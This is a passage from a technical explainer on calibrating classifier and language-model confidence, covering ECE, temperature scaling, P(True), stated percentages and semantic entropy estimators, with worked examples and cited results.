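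Guo and colleagues brought these measures to wide attention in machine learning by comparing a five-layer LeNet, a design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the ResNet had an error rate of 28%, compared with 45% for LeNet. But the ResNet's average confidence was far higher than its accuracy, while LeNet's closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet's ECE was 16.5%, and LeNet's was 4.9%.

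The study then varied one feature of a network at a time:

- **Depth and width:** ECE grew substantially as ResNets gained more layers, or more filters (the units that detect visual patterns) in each layer.
- **Batch normalisation:** This technique rescales the values passed between layers, which makes deep networks easier to train. Adding it to a six-layer network slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration.
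- **Weight decay:** This is a penalty on large weights that discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Calibration kept improving with more weight decay, well past the amount that gave the best accuracy.

Guo and colleagues propose a mechanism, though they do not claim to have established causes. A large network eventually classifies almost all its training examples correctly, but it can still reduce its log loss on them by becoming more confident. As a result, it ends up more confident than its accuracy on new examples justifies.

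The training record of one 110-layer ResNet is consistent with this. Late in training, its log loss on test images got worse while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. The two can move in opposite directions because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. For example, a system might answer two-option questions with confidence 0.75 and be right 71% of the time, which gives an average log loss of 0.61. If its accuracy rises to 73% and its confidence to 0.95, its average log loss rises to 0.85.

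### Later networks

More accurate networks are not always worse calibrated, although the 2017 results led to a common belief that they are. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families, mainly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two of the newest families, Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated. Unlike LeNet and ResNet, they don't rely on convolution, which slides small filters across an image.

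Within most families, larger models had slightly higher ECE on ordinary ImageNet photographs, though they were also more accurate. But on heavily corrupted images, larger models were generally better calibrated. The amount of training data did not explain the differences between families. One ResNet-based model had an ECE of about 0.018 after correction whether its initial training used 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture is important, but they compared existing designs and did not isolate the feature responsible.

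In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer image classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with three older ones, and found that the newer models were underconfident rather than overconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. When the images were corrupted, the newer models' accuracy fell towards their confidence and their ECE improved.

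These results did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the architectures on ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retina images, and the two convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than the other two. On corrupted skin images, ECE rose along with classification error for every architecture. The study covers only six models and does not identify why the newer ones are underconfident. One possible cause is heavier regularisation (techniques such as weight decay that limit overfitting), which would fit the weight decay result from 2017.

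Small classifiers can also be overconfident. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is inherently overconfident even with few parameters and a large data set. Neither a classifier's age nor its size is enough to predict its calibration, so calibration has to be measured for each model and kind of data.

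### Three ways to correct confidence

One can correct a poorly calibrated classifier without retraining it by fitting a function that converts its outputs into better-calibrated probabilities, using labelled examples that were not part of its training.

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, is for problems with two classes. It takes the classifier's score z for the positive class and computes a new probability:

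$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}$$

The numbers a and b are chosen to minimise log loss on the labelled examples. A value of a below 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and b shifts them all towards one class. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.1, a score of 3 gives a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.95.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected probability should never fall as the original probability rises. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. Suppose equally large groups with stated probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have true frequencies of 0.55, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80. The second and third frequencies are in the wrong order, so the method averages them and outputs 0.55, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.80. Because it assumes so little, isotonic regression can correct errors of many shapes, but it can also fit noise in a small sample.

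Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for calibration, works with any number of classes. It divides all the scores by one positive number T before softmax, as sampling temperature does, but T is chosen to minimise log loss on the labelled examples and then stays fixed. T is above 1 for an overconfident classifier and below 1 for an underconfident one.

Dividing every score by the same positive number leaves the highest score highest, so the predicted class can't change, and neither can the accuracy.

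With more than two classes, however, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Suppose one input has scores of 3, 2.2, −10 and −10, and another has 3, 1, 1 and 1. Their confidences are 0.69 and 0.71 at T = 1, but 0.60 and 0.48 at T = 2, so the order reverses. Temperature scaling can therefore change AUROC, even though it never changes accuracy.

In the example with 200 predictions, no single temperature can calibrate both groups. If the questions have two options each, log loss is lowest at T = 1.98, which lowers the confidence of 0.95 to 0.82 and that of 0.65 to 0.58. The first group is now nearly calibrated, but the second, which was perfectly calibrated, has become underconfident. ECE falls only from 0.075 to 0.044. Isotonic regression would map 0.95 to 0.80, leave 0.65 unchanged and reduce ECE on these predictions to zero. Platt scaling could do the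 same with a = 0.33 and b = 0.41 if the positive class were "the prediction is right".

### Results before and after correction

The simplest method did best in most of the 2017 tests. The table gives some of the ECE figures Guo and colleagues report. Matrix scaling extends Platt scaling to many classes by replacing *a* with a matrix of weights that combines all the scores, and *b* with one number per class.

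| Data | Network | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 4.99% | 1.26% | 25.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.35% | 2.02% | 13.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.60% | 0.81% | 0.83% | 1.00% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 4.77% | 1.86% | did not converge |
| News articles, 20 topics | Deep averaging network | 8.02% | 5.52% | 4.11% | 9.10% |
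| Film reviews, 2 classes | TreeLSTM | 6.63% | 1.65% | 1.84% | 1.84% |
| Reuters articles, 8 topics | Deep averaging network | 0.85% | 1.15% | 0.91% | 1.58% |

Matrix scaling can represent any correction that temperature scaling can, so its poor results on CIFAR-100 must come from fitting its parameters. With 100 classes it has 10,100 of them, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 labelled images to fit them. The success of temperature scaling also suggests that most of the calibration error in these networks was general overconfidence, which a single parameter can correct. On the Reuters articles, where ECE was already below 1%, none of the methods in the table improved it.

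When there are many classes, isotonic regression can also change which class has the highest probability, because it is usually applied by fitting a separate function for each class and rescaling the results to sum to 1. It raised the error rate of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 27.83% to 28.41%, while temperature scaling left the error rate unchanged.

Clarté and colleagues report similar gains for eight image classifiers, all of which needed a temperature above 1. For one network on CIFAR-10, setting T = 1.78 lowered the ECE from 7.9% to 3.0% and the Brier score, summed over all ten classes, from 0.204 to 0.186. They also tried choosing the T at which average confidence equals accuracy on the labelled examples. This simpler rule gave almost the same temperatures and results.

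Temperature scaling isn't always the best choice. Hekler and colleagues found that it reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016, but an accuracy-preserving version of isotonic regression did better for every architecture they tested. On their medical data sets, one of which has only 780 images, temperature scaling was more reliable than the flexible methods.

### The data needed for correction

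All these methods need examples with known answers, because log loss and accuracy can't be calculated without those answers. The examples can't be ones the network was trained on. A large network gets almost all of its training examples right, so high confidence on them looks justified, and a temperature fitted to them wouldn't correct the network's overconfidence on new examples.

The examples must also resemble the inputs the classifier will meet in use, because the relation between confidence and accuracy that a temperature is fitted to can change with the kind of data. Hekler and colleagues fitted corrections on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then tested them on corrupted versions with five levels of severity. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level and by 0.034 at the fifth, compared with no correction.

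The likely reason is that EVA is underconfident on ordinary photographs, so the correction raises its confidence. Its accuracy is much lower on badly corrupted images, so the extra confidence is unwarranted there. An older, overconfident network usually becomes even more overconfident on unfamiliar data, so lowering its confidence still helps, though not enough. Consistent with this, correction still helped the older ResNet and Vision Transformer on two sets of new photographs, one chosen to be especially difficult.

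Some methods are designed to keep a classifier better calibrated when the data change. *TrustMix* (2026) compares corrections fitted only on ordinary images and tested on the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its own method had the lowest ECE on the corrupted images, or tied for the lowest, with every network tested, but other methods sometimes had lower log loss. When the change in the data is known, the more direct solution is to label a sample of the new inputs and refit the correction.

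A single label can be misleading when people disagree about the right answer. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the standard methods assume each example has one correct label. If 60 of 100 people say that a blurred photograph shows a cat and 40 say that it shows a dog, the usual label is "cat", and a confidence of 0.99 in "cat" counts as justified. The paper instead fits the correction to the whole distribution of people's labels, without retraining the network. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) also judges calibration against such distributions, using photographs and pairs of sentences that many people have labelled.

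## Why the definition does not carry over to free-form text

The measures and corrections described so far all start from a classifier that gives one probability to each class on a fixed list. They rely on four assumptions: only one answer can be right, the possible answers can be listed, each answer has one probability, and an answer is right if it matches the label. None of these assumptions holds reliably when a language model replies in its own words.

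### One answer, many phrasings

A language model's probabilities over complete strings sum to 1 because the model writes exactly one string each time. But two different strings can both be right. Any probability assigned to "France's capital is Paris" can't also go to "The capital of France is Paris", even though both give the same answer.

Suppose a model can phrase the right answer to a question in seven ways, each with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer in only one way, with probability 0.3. The right answer has a total probability of 0.7, so samples from the model would be right 70% of the time, but the most probable string is wrong. A classifier that treated these eight strings as separate classes would predict the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.3.

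Phrasing also distorts the measured confidence when the most probable string expresses the most probable meaning. Suppose that, for each of 100 questions, a model gives one meaning a probability of 0.8, split equally over four phrasings, and spreads the rest thinly over other answers. If the favoured meaning is right for 80 of the questions, its probability is calibrated. But each phrasing has a probability of only 0.2, and an evaluator who takes that as the model's confidence will conclude that the model is underconfident by 60 percentage points. This gap comes entirely from the number of phrasings, and would be 40 points with two phrasings and 70 with eight.

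A correction fitted to labelled examples could map 0.2 to 0.8 in this case, but only because every question has the same number of phrasings. The table shows three questions with different numbers of phrasings.

| Question | Probability of the top meaning | Equally likely phrasings | Probability of each string |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The string probabilities rank the questions in the opposite order from the meaning probabilities. Isotonic regression can't fix this, because it never reverses the order of two scores. The string probabilities would also have a poor AUROC if the meaning probabilities were accurate. Kuhn and colleagues cite an earlier study of generated answers that found only a weak correlation between an answer's log-probability and its correctness.

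Some answers overlap without being paraphrases. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The longer answer is more specific, but both can be right, so grouping strings with identical meanings would still leave some groups that don't exclude each other.

### Answers that nobody can list

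The natural remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the strings that share a meaning:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Here x is the question, c is a meaning, and the sum runs over every string s that expresses it. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate p(s | x) for a given string, but finding all the strings is difficult. An evaluator who thought of only three of the seven phrasings above would get a total of 0.3 for the right answer, the same as for the wrong one. Every overlooked phrasing lowers the total, so a sum over known phrasings is only a lower bound on the probability of c.

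Softmax gives a classifier a probability for every class at once, but Kuhn and colleagues conclude that a Brier score over meanings is intractable for free-form text. That score can still be estimated from samples, and semantic entropy, their own measure of uncertainty, relies on sampled answers.

### Length

A string's probability also falls with its length. Length normalisation compensates by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but the result is not the probability of any event. If each of twenty tokens has probability 0.9, the mean is 0.9, but the model generates that string only 12% of the time. The calculation also doesn't take into account whether the answer is right.

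In the earlier example, the string "Paris" had a probability of 0.45 and the full sentence had 0.20. Length normalisation changes these to 0.67 and 0.82, which add up to 1.49. The model can write only one of the two strings, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The sentence also now scores higher than the single word, because most of its tokens are easy to predict once the sentence has begun.

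Length normalisation can hide a low probability on the token that matters if the other tokens are easy to predict. Suppose an answer has eight tokens, and the token that names a city has a probability of 0.3 while the other seven have a probability of 0.98 each. The length-normalised probability of the answer is 0.85.

Kuhn and colleagues interpret length normalisation as an assumption that longer answers are, on average, no more uncertain than shorter ones. The assumption is sometimes roughly true. In their experiments, normalising made a large difference on CoQA, where the questions are about short passages and the answers vary in length, but none on TriviaQA, where nearly all the answers are very short.

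A score that isn't a probability can still happen to match accuracy on a particular set of questions. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which length-normalised probabilities for GPT-3's free-form answers were better calibrated than the confidence of BERT, an older language model trained on labelled examples. But there is no general reason to expect such a match on other questions.

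*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar score, the plain average of the token probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, the score's ECE was 0.17 on TriviaQA, 0.45 on Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches, and 0.53 on SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions. Post-training accounts for some of the error, since on TriviaQA the score was much closer to accuracy for base models than for their post-trained versions.

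### Tokens, strings and meanings

Next-token probabilities can be well calibrated even when these scores are not. Nakkiran and colleagues cite strong evidence that next-token calibration is typical of base models. When such a model gives its top token a probability of 0.7, that token comes next in about 70% of similar cases. But this does not guarantee that the model's confidence in a whole answer is calibrated.

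Suppose every answer has two tokens, first an opening word that affects only the phrasing, then the name of a city. The model always gives its top token a probability of 80%, and that token matches the reference text for every opening word but for only 60% of the cities. Its accuracy over all tokens is therefore 80%, so it is calibrated. But the meaning of the answer depends only on the city, where the model is 80% confident and right 60% of the time. Underconfidence about wording has cancelled out overconfidence about facts, just as history questions cancelled out geography questions in the earlier example.

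Testing each position separately would expose that error but could miss others. Suppose an answer has two tokens, both of which matter, and the model gives its top choice for each a probability of 0.5. Evaluators normally test the second token after the correct first token, even if the model preferred a different one. If the model's top choice for the second token is right exactly when its top choice for the first is wrong, each position is right half the time and looks calibrated. Yet the string of both top choices, which has a probability of 0.25, is never right.

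Full calibration over strings would be enough to guarantee calibrated meanings. Take all the questions for which the model has the same distribution q over strings. Full calibration requires each string s to be the reference answer to a share q(s) of them. For any fixed group of strings c, it follows that

$$P(Y \in c \mid p = q) = \sum_{s \in c} P(Y = s \mid p = q) = \sum_{s \in c} q(s)$$

Here Y is the reference answer and p is the model's distribution. The probabilities add because the reference answer is exactly one string. In the example with seven phrasings, each phrasing would be the reference answer to 10% of such questions, so their shared meaning would be right for 70%.

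The grouping of answers has to be the same for all questions with the same q. "Paris" and "the French capital" mean the same thing in reply to a question about cities, but not in reply to "Who abducted Helen of Troy?" If these questions needed different groupings, the frequencies could be right for all of them together but wrong for each kind of question.

Full calibration over strings is impractical to test, because two questions will almost never produce identical distributions over so many strings. It is also stricter than most users need. A model that writes "It's Paris" more often than the reference texts do would count as miscalibrated, even if it gave each meaning the right probability. Nakkiran and colleagues instead define calibration relative to a chosen rule for grouping strings, so a model can be calibrated under one rule and miscalibrated under another.

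### Deciding what counts as correct

A classifier's prediction is correct if it matches the label. A free-form answer rarely matches the reference answer word for word, so the evaluator needs a rule for accepting other wordings. Kuhn and colleagues accepted an answer if its Rouge-L score against the reference was above 0.3. Rouge-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common, in the same order but not necessarily side by side.

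Such rules can err in both directions. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" shares only one word with it. The common version of Rouge-L, which combines the fraction of each text that matches the other, gives 0.29, so the rule rejects a right answer. If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Rome" matches five of six words and scores 0.83, so the rule accepts a wrong answer. Kuhn and colleagues found that their results held up under other rules, including exact matching, but those results concerned AUROC.

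Grading errors affect measured calibration because they change the accuracy that the evaluator compares with confidence. If a model has a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, but the grading rule rejects a tenth of its right answers, its measured accuracy falls to 72% and it looks overconfident by 8 percentage points. Many recent studies use another language model as the grader. Tan and colleagues did so and had people check its verdicts.

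Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, point out that a fixed reference answer can't represent the full range of acceptable replies in open conversation, a limitation that no matching rule removes.

When a question has several right answers that differ in meaning, the probability a model gives an answer is not the probability that the answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A composite integer is a product of smaller whole numbers, and there are 74 in this range. A model that picks a number from this range at random will be right 74% of the time, although each answer has a probability of only 0.01. Grouping phrasings by meaning doesn't help, because "12" and "15" are both right but mean different things.

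### Offering the model options

Multiple-choice questions avoid these problems because the whole answer is a single letter. Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on such questions, comparing the probabilities the models gave to the letters with how often each option was right. The questions came from BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and several other sets, including MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects.

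The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included example questions with answers. It was worse in BIG Bench's default format, where an option could be several tokens long. Kadavath and colleagues stress that the model must see the options before it answers. Otherwise, they would not expect its probabilities to be calibrated, because it could phrase or specify each option in many ways.

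A model's probability for one of several listed options isn't its confidence in the same answer in free-form text. Suppose that, without options, a model gives Sydney 0.6, Canberra 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1 as the capital of Australia. If the options are Canberra, Melbourne and Perth, and the model's probabilities keep the same proportions, Canberra rises to 0.75 because the list leaves out Sydney, the model's most likely mistake.

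Another experiment by Kadavath and colleagues suggests that this dependence on the list matters in practice. They replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above", so models could no longer rely only on comparing the listed answers. On MMLU, accuracy fell sharply and calibration became much worse. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and 20 examples in the prompt did not fix this.

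Post-training often makes a well-calibrated model less calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 report shows the base model's calibration curve clearly closer to the diagonal than the post-trained model's. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF also looked badly calibrated at first, but dividing their scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three sets of questions. On a two-option question, that temperature turns a probability of 0.98 into 0.83. The researchers warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that a single temperature can't correct.

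The overconfidence is widespread. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using about 600,000 prompts. They measured confidence as the probability of the token for the chosen letter, and most of the models were clearly overconfident. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) also reports overconfidence in post-trained models on MMLU.

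In tests by Plaut and colleagues, more accurate models were not better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with 14 models, but accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.83. GPT-4 Turbo was right on 87% of questions and had an average AUROC of 0.855, while Falcon 7B was right on 29% and had an average AUROC of 0.518, barely better than chance. So post-training had left the better models' probabilities too high, but they still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

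Plaut and colleagues used this to let models abstain. They awarded 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −2 for a wrong one. If the probabilities were calibrated, the best threshold for answering would be 2/3, and no further data would be needed to set it. They instead chose each model's threshold using 20 questions with known answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 60.0 to 65.2.

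### Asking whether an answer is true

Most people do not give a chatbot a list of options. Kadavath and colleagues therefore devised P(True), a method that turns a free-form answer into a two-option question. The model first answers in its own words. It then gets a new prompt containing the question and that answer, labelled the "proposed answer", and has to choose whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The method takes the probability the model assigns to A as its confidence in the answer.

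The two options are mutually exclusive, and the event being predicted is the one that matters, that the answer is correct. Probability is no longer split among different wordings of the same answer, and the method works even for questions with several right answers. But P(True) comes from a separate prompt for each answer, so the values for different answers need not be consistent. A model could give Paris a P(True) of 0.8 and Rome 0.5 for the same question, even when at most one can be right.

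Kadavath and colleagues first tried the format on human-written answers, using the right option and a random wrong option from each BIG Bench question. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

The model's own answers were harder to judge. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. One likely reason is that a model's wrong answers are ones it rates as plausible, while a random wrong option is often easy to reject. Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge, which is consistent with this explanation.

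Showing the model five of its own sampled answers in the prompt before asking about one of them improved results on short answers but helped less with computer programs and worked solutions to math problems. Including 20 solved examples in the prompt mainly improved calibration rather than AUROC. With these examples, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than the rest.

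P(True) has not always worked as well with other models. Farquhar and colleagues compared methods over 30 combinations of models and question sets, using post-trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.790 for semantic entropy. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so it may be more competitive for the much larger models now in use. These figures measure ranking, not whether a P(True) of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right.

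Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and used the share that were correct as the target. Models trained on trivia made very well calibrated predictions on new trivia questions, but their predictions were often poorly calibrated on other tasks. On one passage-completion task, the predictions were far too low for almost every question. Training on that task as well removed the problem, so this approach needs labelled examples that resemble the questions a model will face.

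### Asking for a percentage

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate for a free-form answer is to ask the model for one. Users can do this with any chatbot, even one that doesn't reveal token probabilities. But the model generates a stated "95%" as text. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting which percentage a writer would put there, and that percentage may not match how often the model's own answers are right.

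Tan and colleagues compared stated percentages with P(True) and average token probabilities on three post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows ECE on two free-form datasets and, for comparison, on MMLU.

| Model | Questions | Average token probability | P(True) | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SQuAD | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
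| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SQuAD | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Olmo 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Olmo 2 7B | SQuAD | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Olmo 2 7B | MMLU | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

No method was best in every case. Stated percentages had the lowest error on SQuAD for all three models, but their ECE was 0.30 or more, which is too high to take the percentages literally.

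Larger and more recent models can do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting, 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, though a human tester had the lowest ECE of all. The difference between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 is well within the variation between repeated runs, and Gemini's ECE is higher than theirs by about as much as its own results varied between runs. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is also recent but smaller, had an ECE of 0.344 and a Brier score of 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% for every answer.

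Because ECE is an average, a low value can also hide large errors at particular confidence levels. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models attach a confidence level to their answers on proof tasks. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an ECE of 0.12. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008, so those answers were about as reliable as its stated confidence implied. Gemini 3.1's error at that level was 0.12. But each model had an error of 0.5 or more for at least one other level.

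Stated confidence is least useful when a model gives almost every answer the same high score. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports on 123 answers that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gave with a confidence of at least 90 out of 100. Their average confidence was 98.5, but only 82.9% were right. In a second test, which buried the relevant evidence, 118 answers had a confidence of at least 90 and five had less. Only one of those five was right, so low confidence seemed to signal a likely error, but it was too rare to catch most of the mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave more varied confidence scores.

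The apparent source of an answer also affects a model's confidence in it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), as described in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), found that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. The question and answer are the same in both cases, so the difference in confidence can't reflect the chance that the answer is right. This effect applies to any method that asks a model to assess its own answer within the same conversation, and it suggests that presenting the answer as someone else's could reduce overconfidence.

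## Clustering sampled answers to compute semantic entropy

Another way to gauge a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and see how much its answers differ in meaning. If ten answers all name Paris, in whatever words, the model probably favours that answer strongly, which is less likely if they name four different cities. Kuhn and colleagues used this idea to define semantic entropy, the entropy of the model's probability distribution over meanings. Computing it requires no list of options, no labelled examples and no further training.

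### The algorithm

The procedure starts by sampling several answers from one model and recording the probability of each string. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question in their main experiments. They used these samples only to measure uncertainty. They graded a separate answer, which they generated with beam search, a method that keeps several promising partial answers at each step to find a likely string.

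The software then groups the samples into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. For example, "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" entail each other. The software attaches the question to each answer before comparing them, because "Paris" on its own isn't a claim and can't entail anything.

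A smaller language model, DeBERTa-large, compares the answers in pairs. It labels each pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and the software runs it once in each direction. The first answer forms the first cluster. The software compares each later answer with one member of every existing cluster, adds it to a cluster if both directions are labeled entailment, and otherwise starts a new one. Ten answers require 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if no two agree. DeBERTa-large sometimes misjudges a pair, so some clusters are too broad or too narrow.

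The last step adds up the probabilities of the strings in each cluster and computes the entropy of the totals:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

Here x is the question and c is a meaning cluster. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three answers to a question about the capital of France.

| Answer string | Probability of the string | Meaning | Probability of the meaning |
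|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | Paris | 0.9 |
| It's Paris | 0.4 | Paris | 0.9 |
| London | 0.1 | London | 0.1 |

The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Merging the two strings that name Paris gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. If the second string had been "Rome", no strings would have been merged and the entropy would have stayed at 0.94.

The difference of 0.62 is the model's uncertainty about phrasing. Within the Paris cluster, the two strings have shares of 5/9 and 4/9, which give an entropy of 0.69. The model gives an answer from this cluster 90% of the time, so phrasing contributes 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62. The same decomposition holds for any set of strings, so merging them never raises the entropy.

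### Counting answers

Some companies do not reveal the probabilities of their models' tokens. Farquhar and colleagues faced this problem with GPT-4 and proposed a version that only counts answers, which they call discrete semantic entropy. The probability of a cluster is simply its share of the samples. If seven of ten answers say one thing, two say another and one says a third, the result is

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.80$$

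Counting gives every sampled answer the same weight. This is reasonable because the model already generates likely answers more often than unlikely ones.

The count-based score is coarse. With ten answers, it is 0 if they all agree and between 0.33 and 2.30 otherwise. Only 42 combinations of cluster sizes are possible, so many questions receive the same score.

Entropy and confidence in the most common answer can rank the same splits differently. Ten answers that split 5–5 have an entropy of 0.69, while a 7–2–1 split has an entropy of 0.80, so by entropy the 5–5 split is more certain. Semantic confidence, the share of answers in the largest cluster, is higher for the 7–2–1 split, at 0.7 compared with 0.5. If those shares were calibrated, the most common answer would be right more often in the 7–2–1 split, despite its higher entropy. One also can't check the calibration of entropy directly,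 because a value such as 0.80 isn't a predicted probability of being right.

### The estimator of 2023

The formula for semantic entropy sums over every possible meaning, but a sample contains only some of them. In their 2023 paper, Kuhn and colleagues estimated the entropy as

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \log p(C_i \mid x)$$

where |C| is the number of clusters in the sample. This formula gives every cluster the same weight, whatever its probability. In the example with Paris at 0.9 and London at 0.1, it gives −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1)/2 = 1.20, while the true entropy is 0.33.

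Kuhn and colleagues describe the estimator as unbiased, meaning that it would equal the true entropy on average over many samples. That would be correct if the formula averaged over sampled answers, but it averages over distinct clusters. If nine of ten answers are Paris and one is London, an average over answers includes −ln 0.9 nine times and −ln 0.1 once, which gives 0.33. The formula includes each term once, giving London the same weight as Paris.

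In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) identify the same error. They point out that the formula wrongly assumes the clusters are random draws from the model's distribution over meanings. They also inspected the 2023 study's code and found that it used the formula this way.

The error can reverse the ranking of two questions by uncertainty. Suppose that on the first question a model gives one meaning a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, and both turn up in the sample. The 2023 formula gives 2.31. If the model is evenly split between two meanings on the second question, the formula gives only 0.69, although the model is far more uncertain there.

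Farquhar and colleagues changed the formula in their 2024 paper. Its Methods section weights each cluster by its estimated probability:

$$SE(x) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} P(C_i \mid x) \log P(C_i \mid x)$$

Before applying the formula, they divide each cluster's probability by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1. This gives the correct 0.33 on the worked example.

In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues write that the change gave much better results, although the two estimators should have the same expected value. In the worked example, their expected values differ. The table gives each estimator's average over all possible sets of ten samples, assuming the string probabilities are known and ignoring the rare sets that lack one of the Paris phrasings.

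| Estimator | Both meanings in the sample | Only Paris in the sample | Average over sets of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (2023) | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Probability weights (2024) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Counts (2024) | depends on the split | 0 | 0.27 |
| True semantic entropy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With more samples, the averages for probability weights and counts approach 0.33, while the average for equal weights approaches 1.20.

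Aichberger and colleagues measured how much the choice of estimator matters by computing AUROC for OPT models with the 2023 estimator and with a corrected one that weights clusters by probability. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters. The TruthfulQA figures need particular caution, for reasons discussed with the later tests.

| Questions | Length-normalised entropy over strings | 2023 estimator | Corrected estimator |
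|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.799 | 0.817 | 0.831 |
| CoQA | 0.732 | 0.745 | 0.767 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.482 | 0.438 | 0.864 |

Even before the correction, the 2023 estimator was better than entropy over strings on TriviaQA and CoQA, so the main finding of 2023 did not depend on the faulty formula. The correction roughly doubled or nearly tripled the estimator's advantage.

### Length normalisation

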